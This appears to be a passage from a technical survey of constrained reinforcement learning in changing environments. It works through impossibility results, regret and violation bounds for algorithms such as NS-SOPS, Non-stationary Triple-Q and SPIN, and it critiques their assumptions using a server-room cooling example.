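Old data mislead a learner because it has to estimate costs from them. Suppose instead that the server-room controller found out every evening how many hot hours each fan setting would have caused that day. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) showed in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that even this information would not be enough if the costs can change arbitrarily from day to day.

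They studied a repeated game in which a decision maker and an opponent each pick an action, and the two actions determine a reward and a penalty. The decision maker wants a high average reward and must keep the average penalty below a threshold in the long run. Her benchmark is the best fixed action, or fixed random mix of actions, that would have met the threshold on average over the whole run. Even if she knows the rules of the game, no strategy can guarantee that she both meets the threshold and matches this benchmark in the long run. In CMDP terms, no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear net violation.

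### Fifty summer days with two possible sequels

A run of 100 days shows why. As before, low fans save 10 units a day, high fans save 4, and the operator tolerates two hot hours a day. There are now three kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Hot hours with low fans | Hot hours with high fans |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0 | 0 |
| Summer | 4 | 0 |
| Heatwave | 6 | 1.9 |

The first 50 days are summer days. The other 50 are either all cool or all heatwave days, and nothing in the first half indicates which. Let $x$ be the number of summer days on which the controller runs the fans low.

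If cool weather follows, running the fans low on all 100 days would have averaged two hot hours a day, so this policy is safe on average, and it saves 1,000 units. The controller saves $200+6x$ units in the first half and at most 500 in the second, so its regret is at least $300-6x$.

If a heatwave follows, the controller will start it with $4x$ hot hours against an allowance of 100. Even with the fans on high, it can then make up only 0.1 hours a day, or 5 hours in all, so its net violation is at least $4x-105$.

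| Low-fan days in the first half | Regret if cool days follow, at least | Net violation if a heatwave follows, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 95 |
| 35 | 90 | 35 |
| 25 | 150 | 0 |

If both halves are ten times as long, every non-zero figure is ten times as large, so at least one of the two totals must grow in proportion to time. Choosing $x$ at random doesn't help, because the same bounds hold for its expected value. Better estimates don't help either, because the controller has to commit to $x$ before the two continuations differ.

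In the proof by Mannor and colleagues, the opponent reacts to the decision maker. In the server room example, the opponent sends summer days as long as the controller has run the fans low on more than three quarters of all days so far. Once that share drops to three quarters, the opponent sends cool days until half of all days have been cool, and then starts again. If the share never drops that far, summer never ends and the controller stays over the limit permanently. If it does drop, then at the end of each cool stretch, running the fans low every day would have been safe on average, but the controller can have run them low on at most 7/8 of the days. In the proof's game, the action that corresponds to low fans always earns 1 and the other never earns more than 0, so the controller's average reward at those moments is at most 7/8, compared with 1 for the benchmark. This gap of at least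 1/8 recurs at the end of every cycle, however long the game runs.

### What the result leaves possible

A learner can still be safe. For example, a controller that always runs the fans high stays within the limit on all three kinds of day and saves 400 units. The theorem shows only that a safe learner can't also match that particular benchmark.

Mannor and colleagues also worked out how much reward a learner can guarantee. Suppose there are only cool and summer days, and let $q$ be the fraction of summer days. The benchmark saves 10 units a day as long as $q$ is at most one half. Beyond that, it has to mix in high fans and saves $4+3/q$, which falls to 7 when every day is a summer day. With a single constraint, the highest reward a learner can guarantee is the largest convex function that lies nowhere above this curve, which here is the straight line $10-3q$. When half of the days are summer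 days, that is 8.5 units instead of 10. The line meets the curve at $q=0$ and $q=1$, so the learner loses nothing in the long run if the weather is always of one kind. It loses reward only when the days are mixed, because it doesn't know the mixture in advance.

Another option is to choose a benchmark that can't offset a long run of violations with later slack. Keeping the fans low throughout breaks the limit on each of the first 50 days and counts as safe only because cool days happen to follow. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) compares the learner with policies that keep to the budget over every window of a given length. With a ten-day window, keeping the fans low throughout would no longer qualify.

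Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, go further and require the benchmark to be a single policy that is safe in every episode. Their algorithm's regret against that policy and its positive violation both grow like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, without any strict feasibility margin. The weight it puts on further violation grows exponentially with the positive violation so far, so unlike the weight described earlier, it rises after an unsafe episode but doesn't fall after a safe one. The agent must see the full table of costs after each episode, and the transition probabilities must stay fixed.

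The weaker benchmark makes the theorem possible, but low regret against it is less valuable. With 50 summer and 50 cool days, the best single policy that is safe every day is the coin toss, which saves 700 units instead of 1,000. If one heatwave day is added, the best such policy can run the fans low only about 2% of the time, even on cool days, and saves about 415. A learner could match that benchmark and still miss most of the savings available on cool days.

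Zhu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem with five states, three actions and five steps per episode, and report that violation grew sublinearly over 3,000 episodes. However, they drew the "adversarial" costs independently from the same seven values in every episode. The distribution of costs never changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about an environment that drifts, let alone one that an opponent controls.

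### Settling for a fraction of the best reward

Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the benchmark that is safe on average and promise only part of its reward. Let $L$ be the number of steps in an episode and $\rho$ the strict feasibility margin, here the largest margin that one policy keeps in every episode. With arbitrarily changing costs, their algorithm earns at least the fraction

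$$\frac{\rho}{L+\rho}$$

of the benchmark's total reward, minus a term of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. Its net violation is also of order $\sqrt T$. Regret still grows in proportion to $T$, as the impossibility result requires.

The fraction comes from a mixture that follows the benchmark with probability $\alpha$ and the policy with margin $\rho$ otherwise. The benchmark can exceed the threshold by at most $L$ in any episode, so the mixture exceeds it by at most $\alpha L-(1-\alpha)\rho$. This bound is zero when $\alpha=\rho/(L+\rho)$. The mixture is then safe in every episode, however the costs change, and a learner can compete with it.

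In the server room, with 24 steps and a margin of 2, the guaranteed fraction is 2/26, or about 8%. If a heatwave can cut the margin to 0.1, the fraction falls to 0.4%. The proof does not include any reward from the safe policy, although running the fans high saves 40% as much as running them low. Always running the fans high would therefore beat the guarantee with no violations. The guarantee is more useful when the safe policy is unknown to the learner, or when the only safe policy earns nothing.

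The algorithm runs two online learners against each other. One adjusts the policy to maximise reward minus cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and the other adjusts the multiplier. The multiplier follows the update rule given earlier, with step size $\eta$, and resetting a negative value to zero can only raise it, so its final value is at least $\eta$ times the net violation. Any upper limit on the multiplier therefore also limits the net violation. Germano and colleagues prove that with $m$ constraints the multipliers add up to at most $20mL^2/\rho^2$, although the algorithm doesn't know $\rho$. Their proof requires both learners to have low regret over every stretch of consecutive episodes, because low regret over the whole run would not rule out a long stretch in which the multiplier keeps growing.

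That limit on the Lagrange multiplier is 2,880 in the server room with a margin of 2. However, the algorithm also caps each multiplier at $T^{1/4}$, and the theorem for changing costs applies only if this cap is at least 2,880, which requires a $T$ of at least about 69 trillion days. The theorem is informative about what happens as $T$ keeps growing, but it guarantees nothing for any controller that someone could build.

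It also needs full feedback on rewards and costs. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and Castiglioni, 2024) removed this requirement while still guaranteeing violation of order $\sqrt T$ and a fraction of the best reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) has a violation bound that no longer depends on the margin. The guaranteed fraction of the best reward still depends on it, so if a heatwave left almost no safe policies, almost no reward would be guaranteed.

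### Making the interval wide enough for the change

The fraction is so small because the guarantee must hold for any change. In their 2024 paper on non-stationary rewards and constraints, Stradi and colleagues instead let the guarantee worsen gradually with the corruption $C$, the summed distance of each episode's average rewards and costs from one fixed reference environment. Their algorithm, NS-SOPS (non-stationary safe optimistic policy search), has regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt T+C$ under bandit feedback. This bound is consistent with the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues because it grows in proportion to $T$ when $C$ does.

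NS-SOPS averages all past observations, as the algorithms for fixed environments do, but its intervals are wider. After $N$ visits to a state-action pair, the half-width for the cost is

$$\xi=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mT|X||A|/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{T}\right\},$$

where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. The square root covers sampling noise. The term $C/N$ covers the worst case in which all the corruption fell on the $N$ episodes that the agent happened to observe, which would shift their average by up to $C/N$ from the reference. The interval has to contain the average cost over all $T$ episodes, and this average can itself lie up to $C/T$ from the reference.

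For a server room with 48 states (cool or hot in each of 24 hours), two actions, $\delta$ = 0.05, $T$ = 10,000 and $N$ = 1,000, the sampling term is 0.09. A corruption of 100 adds 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, so the half-width is 0.20. A corruption of 1,000 adds 1.1, and the formula caps the half-width at 1. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the interval then contains every possible cost, even after 1,000 visits.

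The widening can also be much larger than necessary for a given action. Suppose a fault raises the costs of fifty state-action pairs by 0.6 for ten episodes. Each pair contributes 6 to the corruption, for a total of 300. The formula uses this total for every pair, including those the fault didn't affect, which adds 0.33 to the half-width after 1,000 visits. Using only the pair's own contribution would add less than 0.01.

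Before each episode, NS-SOPS picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost meets the threshold. If no policy qualifies, it runs an arbitrary one. Like Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP, it therefore permits untried actions and limits total violations without preventing them.

More corruption makes the algorithm more lenient. Suppose an action is permissible if it causes a hot hour at most 25% of the time, and 350 out of 1,000 trials were hot. With the sampling term alone, the lower end of the interval is 26%, so an optimistic learner rejects the action. With a corruption of 100, the lower end is 15%, so the learner accepts it. A cautious operator would instead become stricter in an unstable environment. Stradi and colleagues need the leniency because they can't bound the regret unless the allowed set contains the best policy that is safe on average.

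The total excess stays bounded because the intervals shrink. After $t$ visits, the excess that can go undetected is roughly $1/\sqrt t+C/t$, and these amounts add up to about $\sqrt T+C\ln T$. However, the intervals describe the average cost over the run, and the cost on a given day may be higher. These differences add up to at most another multiple of $C$, which fits within the total, but they may all occur in the same week.

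In full, the violation bound is of order

$$L|X|\sqrt{|A|T\ln(mT|X||A|/\delta)}+|X||A|\,C\ln T .$$

Even without the constant in front, the first term stays above the worst possible total for the small server room, which grows by 22 excess hours a day, for about 100,000 days. By the end of that period, each unit of corruption adds about 1,100 hours to the second term. Like the theorems for the other algorithms, this one shows how violation scales in the long run, but an operator could not use it to calculate how many hot hours to expect.

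### Guessing the corruption

NS-SOPS takes $C$ as an input, but an operator would rarely know it. If the estimate is too high, the violation bound grows to match it. If the estimate is too low, the violation bound doesn't change, but the narrower intervals may exclude the best policy, and the regret guarantee fails. An operator who cares only about safety should therefore guess low.

When $C$ is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of NS-SOPS under a master procedure, Lag-FTRL. The first copy assumes a corruption level of 2, and each later copy doubles it. With 10,000 episodes, 14 copies are enough, and the last one assumes 16,384. Before each episode, the master draws one copy at random, with probabilities that depend on past performance, and runs its policy. Only that copy receives the resulting data.

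The master scores each copy by the reward it missed plus a penalty $\Lambda$ times its positive violation, where $\Lambda=(Lm+1)/\rho$. If it scored copies on reward alone, it would favour those with the highest guesses, because they permit unsafe policies, which often get more reward. $\Lambda$ is high enough that no unsafe policy can gain from its violations in the averaged problem. In the server room, $\Lambda$ is 12.5 per hot hour with a margin of 2, and 250 with a margin of 0.1. The master observes the results of only one copy at a time, so it corrects for this by dividing each score by the probability of having chosen that copy.

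With this procedure, regret and positive violation remain of order $\sqrt T+C$, apart from extra logarithmic factors and a factor of $m^2$. The master no longer needs $C$ as an input, but it does need $\rho$ or a lower bound on it, which is also hard to obtain in a changing environment. It estimates a copy's violation from the average of that copy's past costs, so after an abrupt change it can keep favouring a copy whose policy has become unsafe. The proof counts the resulting violations in the $C$ term. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues present the same approach with the same bounds in *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*.

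### Counting only changes in the constraints

In the 2024 paper, $C$ is the larger of the corruption in the rewards and the corruption in the costs. If electricity prices fluctuate while the heating behaviour of the room stays constant, the bound on violation gets worse even though the constraints have not changed. The 2026 bandit paper by Stradi and colleagues corrects this for problems without states by making $C$ measure only changes in the constraints, while the rewards may change arbitrarily. When the learner sees the costs of all actions after each round, regret and positive violation are again of order $\sqrt T+C$, and the learner doesn't need to know $C$ or use a master procedure.

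The proof uses the same kind of mixture as the one behind Germano and colleagues' fraction. Since the learner doesn't know $C$, it uses intervals with the sampling term only, and these may exclude the best strategy. But a mixture that follows the best strategy with probability

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\rho}{\rho+2C/t}$$

and a strictly safe one otherwise is always within the allowed set (with high probability). For a margin of 0.1 and $C$ = 100, this probability is one third in round 1,000 and 83% in round 10,000. With arbitrary change, the corresponding fraction is $\rho/(1+\rho)$, or 9%, and it never improves. Limited corruption lets it rise towards one because a fixed amount of corruption matters less and less in a growing average. The total loss from following the mixture is of order $(C/\rho)\ln T$.

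This argument fails under bandit feedback on costs, because the average for an action improves only when the learner takes it. The 2026 algorithm therefore starts by taking every action $\sqrt T$ times. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, it explores for 500 rounds without regard for the limit. Positive violation is still of order $\sqrt T+C$, but regret rises to order $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, when $C$ = 100 the violation bound is about 200, but the regret bound is more than 10,000, the most any learner could lose. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some additional regret is unavoidable when rewards change arbitrarily and $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$.

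### Why these bounds and dynamic-regret bounds have no common ranking

Other algorithms, such as Ding and Lavaei's PROPD-PPO, which restarts periodically, and Wei and colleagues' Non-stationary Triple-Q, have bounds on dynamic regret in terms of a variation budget. In general, $\sqrt T+C$ is neither better nor worse than those bounds.

Either benchmark can be the harder one to match. In the earlier example of winter and summer days, the single policy that is safe on average saved more than the best sequence of daily safe policies. For an example of the reverse, suppose a 100-day run has two harmless cooling settings. One saves 10 units a day in the first half and nothing in the second, and the other does the opposite. The best sequence then saves 1,000 units, while the best single policy saves 500.

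The measures of change can also rank runs differently. As in the earlier table, a cost that switches once halfway through a run can have a much smaller variation budget but a much larger corruption than one that alternates slightly, so which kind of bound is more informative can depend on the run.

Stradi and colleagues (2024) point out that the dynamic-regret bounds in previous papers grow much faster with $T$ than their own bounds, even if the total change stays constant as the run gets longer. This comparison is fair when both the variation budget and the corruption stay constant, as with a brief fault. It isn't fair for a single permanent switch halfway through the run, because the corruption then grows in proportion to $T$ while the variation budget stays constant.

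The two approaches also count violations differently. PROPD-PPO and Non-stationary Triple-Q bound net violation, while NS-SOPS has a stricter bound on positive violation. But the first two allow the transition probabilities to change, and the theorem for NS-SOPS does not apply if they do, for example if the room starts to heat up faster.

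## Zero net violation when the amount of change is unknown

A learner that discards its old data at set intervals needs to know how long those intervals should be. The best length depends on the variation budget, because old data become misleading sooner when the environment changes faster, but an operator seldom knows the budget. The owner of the server room may expect dust to clog the filters without knowing how much warmer the room will get. Ding and Lavaei's PROPD-PPO takes the budget as an input. Wei and colleagues (2023) present a method that tries several budgets while it runs, and they claim that it achieves zero constraint violation.

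The method builds on Triple-Q, an algorithm for fixed environments that Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) introduced in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. "Model-free" means the agent learns the value of each action without estimating transition probabilities.

### Two value tables and a queue

Triple-Q works with utilities instead of costs. In the server room it counts cool hours, so the limit of two hot hours a day becomes a requirement of at least 22 cool ones. The algorithm keeps three things in memory:

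- The reward table $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The utility table $C_h(s,a)$ does the same for cool hours.
- The virtual queue $Z$ is a single number that stores the accumulated shortfall in cool hours.

The third term comes from the theory of communication networks. Required cool hours lengthen the queue, like jobs arriving at a server, and the cool hours that the controller delivers shorten it. $Z$ is the backlog.

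At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q_h(s,a)+\frac{Z}{\eta}\,C_h(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The ratio $Z/\eta$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. On the summer days from before, low fans therefore win as long as $Z/\eta$ is below 1.5.

Triple-Q updates both the reward table and the utility table with the action that has the highest combined score, so that both describe the same behaviour. If it instead updated each table with the later action that maximises that table's own value, the reward estimates would be based on low fan speeds for the rest of the day and the utility estimates on high fan speeds, and no policy could achieve both.

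### One frame of the algorithm

Non-stationary Triple-Q divides the $K$ episodes into frames of $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes, where $B$ is the variation budget. For a million days and a budget of 1, a frame lasts 3,981 days. A budget of 8 shortens it to 995. Each frame goes as follows:

1. The algorithm clears its visit counts and sets every entry in both tables to $H$, the most that an episode can yield. This makes untried actions look attractive.
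2. It picks actions by the combined score, with $Z$ held constant throughout the frame.
3. After each step, it moves the relevant entries towards what it has just observed, plus two bonuses.
4. At the end of the frame, it compares the average estimated utility with a target slightly above the requirement and updates the queue.

The update in the third step, for the reward table, is

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t+2H\tilde b\big).$$

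Here $r$ is the reward, $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the table's estimate for the next state, and $t$ counts the visits in this frame. The learning rate $\alpha_t$ equals 1 on the first visit, so the first observation replaces the starting value. The bonus $b_t$ covers sampling noise and shrinks with more visits.

The last term, $2H\tilde b$, is the bonus for drift. Here $\tilde b$ is an upper limit on the change within any one frame, and Wei and colleagues show that such a change can shift a policy's value by at most $H\tilde b$. The bonus includes this amount twice, once for outdated transitions in the data and once for changes in the value of later steps. With both allowances, the combined score stays at or above its true value with high probability, so the agent doesn't overlook a good action because of old data.

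The utility table gets the same bonus, which makes actions look safer than the observations suggest. In the server room, with a million days and a budget of 1, the drift bonus can add 4.6 cool hours to the estimate for a whole day. As with NS-SOPS, more expected drift makes the estimates more optimistic, so any caution has to come from the target in the fourth step.

Restarting usually raises regret. Without constraints, the regret bounds that Wei and colleagues cite rise from order $\sqrt K$ in a fixed environment to $K^{2/3}$ in a changing one. Triple-Q works in frames because a new value of $Z$ changes what the tables have to learn. Updating the queue too often would give the tables too little time to learn, and updating it too rarely would leave violations uncorrected for too long. Because Triple-Q already has these frames, adding restarts leaves the regret at order $K^{4/5}$, with an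 extra factor of $B^{1/3}$ for drift.

### How a tighter target produces zero violation

Let $\rho$ be the required utility, $L$ the number of episodes in a frame and $\bar C$ the sum of the estimated utilities over the frame. The queue update is

$$Z\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ Z+\rho+\epsilon-\frac{\bar C}{L}\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of tightening. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the controller aims for 22.2 cool hours a day instead of 22.

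As with Germano and colleagues' multiplier, the final value of the queue limits how far the estimated utilities fell short of the target. Summing over all frames gives

$$\text{net violation}\ \le\ L\,Z_{\text{end}}+E-K\epsilon,$$

where $E$ is the total by which the utility table overestimated the true utilities. Suppose that 10,000 days in frames of 100 end with a queue of 5 and a total overestimate of 300 cool hours. Without tightening, the bound is 500 + 300 = 800 hours. A tightening of 0.1 subtracts 1,000 and brings it to −200. Wei and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ in proportion to $K^{-1/5}$, so $K\epsilon$ grows like $K^{4/5}$, as fast as the other two terms, and the constant in front makes it the largest of the three.

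Tightening the constraint reduces reward. To reach 22.2 cool hours on summer days, the controller can use the earlier coin toss on 90% of days and run the fans high on the rest, which saves 6.7 units a day on average instead of 7. In general, the loss per episode is at most $H\epsilon/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the strict feasibility margin. Since $\epsilon$ shrinks like $K^{-1/5}$, this loss alone adds up to order $K^{4/5}$ over $K$ episodes.

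### An assumption that excludes sudden changes

The proof for the tabular version, which keeps a table entry for every state and action, needs more than a limit on total drift. $\tilde b$ must be at least as large as the change in any frame, and $\tilde b$ times the number of frames must not exceed $B$. Together, these conditions require the drift to be small and nearly equal across frames. Wei and colleagues note that such an assumption is common in work on changing environments.

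The cost that switches once from 0.2 to 0.8 has a variation budget of 0.6. With a million episodes, the algorithm would use about 179 frames, and the theorem would assume that no frame contains a change larger than 0.0034. The switch puts the whole 0.6 into one frame. To satisfy the assumption, the operator would have to declare a budget of about 3.4 million, and the formula would then make each frame shorter than one episode. The tabular theorem is therefore useful for a filter that clogs steadily but not for new servers that go live overnight.

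Wei and colleagues also give a version for problems with too many states to list. It assumes that rewards, utilities and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Like the tabular version, it restarts, but it doesn't need a limit on the change per frame, so its theorem can cover a single switch. When the budget is known, its regret and net violation are both of order $K^{3/4}$, and tightening can again bring the net violation to zero for large enough $K$. The tabular version needs less memory. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 24 steps, each of its tables has 240,000 entries, while the linear version could need up to 240 million counts for the same problem.

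### Trying out several budgets

The frame length depends on $B$, so when $B$ is unknown, it has to be guessed. Wei and colleagues adapt "bandit over bandit", a method from unconstrained problems. An outer bandit learner chooses among possible budgets, and an inner learner runs Non-stationary Triple-Q with the chosen budget.

The outer learner divides the run into epochs of $W=K^{5/9}$ episodes, so a million episodes give about 464 epochs of 2,154 episodes each. It chooses from roughly nine guesses, each about 2.7 times the one before. At the start of each epoch, it draws one at random, favouring those that have scored well, and starts a new copy of the inner algorithm. Afterwards, it updates that guess's weight.

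Like Lag-FTRL, the outer learner can't score guesses on reward alone. Giving a score of zero to every epoch that misses the requirement would treat a narrow miss and a disaster alike. Wei and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the utility, $1/K^{1/9}$, in all cases and count the reward only if the epoch's total utility met the requirement. For a million summer days, before normalisation, the scores per day would look like this:

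| Reward per day | Cool hours per day | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22 | 11.7 |
| 7.15 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.3 |

A guess that misses the limit by six minutes a day gets no credit for reward and scores only slightly better than one that misses it by two hours a day. The score also uses the total over a whole epoch, so a cool spring can offset overheating in the summer.

The extra layer raises regret from order $K^{4/5}$ to $K^{8/9}$. An inner run of $W$ episodes has regret of order $W^{4/5}$, so the $K/W$ runs together have regret of order $K/W^{1/5}$, which is $K^{8/9}$ for $W=K^{5/9}$. Longer epochs would reduce this part of the regret but give the outer learner fewer attempts to find a good guess. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the budget, regret over a million episodes is about 63,000 with a known budget and 215,000 with an unknown one. Halving the average regret per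 episode takes 32 times as many episodes when the budget is known and 512 times as many when it is unknown.

Each new copy also starts with an empty queue, so it loses the penalty on hot hours that the previous copy had built up. The controller then has to build up a new backlog before it stops running the fans on low. With a guess of 1, a tightening of 0.2 and exact value tables, this would take the first 400 days of every 2,154-day epoch.

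For the linear version, an unknown budget raises the regret from order $K^{3/4}$ to $K^{7/8}$. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues recover $K^{3/4}$ by replacing the small fixed weight on utility with a second Lagrange multiplier, which the outer learner updates after every epoch. However, the bound on net violation then rises from zero to order $K^{3/4}$, and the operator has to know the margin $\delta$ instead of the budget, because the cap on the multiplier depends on $\delta$.

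### What "zero violation" allows

In these theorems, the violation is the expected sum, over all episodes, of $\rho$ minus the policy's utility. Zero violation means that this net total is at most zero by the end of the run. The 2021 paper also proves that the net total is at most zero with high probability in a fixed environment, but the theorems for changing environments cover only the expected value.

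The difference between net and positive violation is especially large here because the price on hot hours stays constant for a whole frame. Consider a million summer days with a declared budget of 1, and suppose for simplicity that both tables are exact and the tightening is 0.2. The formula for $\eta$ gives 15.8, so the controller runs the fans low until $Z$ exceeds 23.8. The queue grows by 2.2 per frame, so this takes 11 frames, or about 43,800 days, and each of those days has four hot hours. After that the controller mostly alternates between the two speeds, like the price-based learner in the earlier summer example, but it keeps each speed for a whole frame of 3,981 days.

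By the end, it has used low fans in 119 frames and high fans in 132. The net violation is about −104,000 hours, so the run satisfies the theorem's guarantee, but the positive violation is about 947,000 hours.

A long cool period would not shorten the first phase, because the queue can't fall below zero and so builds up no extra caution before summer. The reset at the end of each frame clears the tables but not the queue, which changes only once per frame.

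In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, a conference talk summary, Wei (2026) describes Triple-Q's learning as "violation-free" and concludes that efficiency and strict safety are compatible. The theorem doesn't support claims this strong, because it bounds only net violation.

### How many episodes the theorem requires

The bound on the queue holds only if $\epsilon$ is at most half the margin. Some policy can then deliver more than the tightened target, and a long queue tends to shrink. Since $\epsilon$ falls only like $K^{-1/5}$, this condition turns into a fifth power. The theorem for a known budget requires

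$$K\ \ge\ \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\delta}\right)^{5},\qquad \iota=128\,\ln\!\big(\sqrt{2SAH}\,K\big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. It also requires $K\ge e^{1/\delta}$, which matters only for very small margins.

In a small problem with five states, two actions, five steps and a margin of 0.5, $\sqrt{SAH^6}$ is about 395. Because $\iota$ depends on $K$, both sides of the condition contain $K$, and the condition first holds when $K$ is about $9\times10^{51}$. At that point $\iota$ is about 15,600 and the expression in brackets is about $2.5\times10^{10}$. At a billion episodes per second, the run would take around $3\times10^{35}$ years. Although $\iota$ is logarithmic, it accounts for about 31 of the 52 orders of magnitude because of its large constant and the powers applied to it.

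Halving the margin or raising the budget $B$ from 1 to 8 multiplies the requirement by slightly more than 32. The budget has this effect because of a factor of $B^{1/3}$ that appears inside the brackets in the derivation but is missing from the theorem's statement.

For an unknown budget, the theorem replaces 16 with 40 and the fifth power with a ninth. In the same example with a budget of 1, and ignoring a hidden constant, the condition requires about $10^{101}$ episodes. It ensures the largest guess on the outer learner's list is at least as large as the true budget. With a million episodes, the formula's largest guess in this example would be about $4\times10^{-27}$, so every guess would amount to assuming no drift. Anyone using the method would need a different list, which the theorem doesn't cover.

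These figures are sufficient conditions for the proofs, not measured thresholds. The net violation may reach zero far sooner, and a better proof might show this. But the theorems don't guarantee zero violation for any run of realistic length. Their formula for $\epsilon$ also gives impossible values at that scale. Over a million days in a two-state server room, it would require about 1.3 billion extra cool hours a day, and the resulting queue would outweigh any reward after a single frame.

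### What the simulations tested

The simulations suggest that the mechanism can work with far fewer episodes. In 2021, Wei and colleagues tested the original Triple-Q in a fixed grid world, where an agent had to reach a destination and was allowed to hit obstacles at most six times. Averaged over five trials, it learned a good policy within that limit in about 20,000 episodes. Their neural-network version, built for a navigation task with continuous movement, learned a safe policy in about 0.45 million training steps, compared with 4.5 million for a rival method, WCSAC. Given the size of the formula's $\epsilon$, the experiments presumably used much less tightening than the theorem prescribes.

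For the changing version, Wei and colleagues used a similar grid world with a limit of five hits and averaged the results over ten trials. All three parts of the environment drifted gradually:

- The reward changed by $0.1/K$ in each episode, up or down at random.
- The cost at every location changed by $0.1/K$ per episode, or 0.1 over the whole run, compared with a cost of 1 for hitting an obstacle.
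- The agent's chosen move initially succeeded with probability 0.95 and gave way to a random move otherwise. This probability also changed by $0.1/K$ per episode.

The description of the last change is ambiguous. If the probability of success rose by 0.1, it would pass 1 halfway through, so the chance of a random move may have risen instead, from 5% to 15%. The difference matters because more reliable moves would make the task safer over time.

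Wei and colleagues report that Non-stationary Triple-Q "quickly" learned a good policy with a cost below the limit, while two other algorithms failed to meet the limit. They don't give the episode at which the cost fell below five hits. One of the other algorithms was designed for changing environments without constraints, so its failure is unsurprising. The failure of the second, the original Triple-Q, is better evidence that the restarts and the drift bonus help.

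The experiment used small, even drift, as the theorem assumes, and the algorithm was given the budget. The experiment didn't include the outer learner, so it provides no evidence about unknown budgets. It also didn't include a sudden change.

### Later work on unknown amounts of change

Later work has improved the measure of violation more than the condition on $K$. Stradi and colleagues combined NS-SOPS with a master procedure for unknown corruption. NS-SOPS bounds positive violation, but only when transition probabilities are fixed. It is a different algorithm from Triple-Q, so its bound doesn't reduce the number of episodes that Triple-Q's proof requires. Wei's 2026 summary mentions the extension of Triple-Q to changing environments but no smaller requirement on $K$.

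*Bandits in Flux* (2026) studies bandit problems, which have no states, under changing constraints. It measures drift by how much the cost functions change from round to round and by how much they vary along the benchmark sequence of actions. It notes that constrained problems include unconstrained ones as a special case, so known lower bounds on dynamic regret still apply. Better constraint handling therefore can't remove the regret caused by drift.

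## Changing the policy only when a forecast says the change is safe

Triple-Q changes its behaviour whenever its estimates change, and its theorem concerns the total violation. A more cautious learner keeps running a policy that people already trust and replaces it only when the data show that the new policy will do at least as well. Researchers call this safe policy improvement, and most of the methods assume a fixed environment. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for environments that drift. Its algorithm, SPIN, forecasts how the trusted policy and the proposed replacement will perform in the coming episodes and compares the forecasts.

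### Safe compared with what?

Let $\rho(\pi,i)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$, and let $k$ be the latest finished episode. From the data $D$ gathered so far, the algorithm picks a policy $\text{alg}(D)$, which has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\text{alg}(D),k+\delta)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi^{\text{safe}},k+\delta)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Here $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is the trusted policy, $\delta$ is the number of episodes to look ahead and $1-\alpha$ is the safety level, for example 95%.

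This condition has no separate cost or threshold, so an operator who cares about hot hours has to subtract them from the reward. Suppose each hot hour subtracts one unit. On a summer day, low fans then score 10 − 4 = 6 and high fans score 4, so low fans count as safe even though they cause four hot hours and the operator tolerates only two. The trusted policy also counts as safe by definition, so a controller that keeps the fans on high meets the condition even if new servers make the room overheat for five hours a day. Tomashevskiy objects that equating safety with performance ignores every limit unrelated to performance. The condition makes more sense where existing practice, such as a doctor's prescription, is a reasonable standard.

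The guarantee also limits how often a change makes things worse, but not how much worse. A limit on the expected loss would account for the size of the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts these two types of guarantee. The 5% applies to each decision separately, so 100 decisions may include five bad ones on average.

### From old records to a forecast

SPIN follows a template called the Seldonian framework, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also applies to language models. One part of the data serves to find a candidate and another part to test it. In SPIN, each round goes as follows:

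1. The algorithm divides its records of past episodes into a training set and a test set. Among many candidates, some look good only by luck, so the final decision uses data that played no part in the search.
2. For any policy it considers, it estimates how that policy would have done in each past episode.
3. It fits a curve to these estimates over time and extends the curve to the coming episodes.
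4. It puts a confidence interval around the forecast. On the training set, it looks for the policy with the highest lower bound.
5. On the test set, it calculates a lower bound for this candidate and an upper bound for the trusted policy, each with an error probability of $\alpha/2$. It deploys the candidate only if the lower bound is above the upper bound.

The second step uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. If $\beta_i$ is the policy that ran in episode $i$, the estimate is

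$$\hat\rho(\pi,i)=\sum_{t}\left(\prod_{l\le t}\frac{\pi(A_i^l\mid S_i^l)}{\beta_i(A_i^l\mid S_i^l)}\right)\gamma^t R_i^t ,$$

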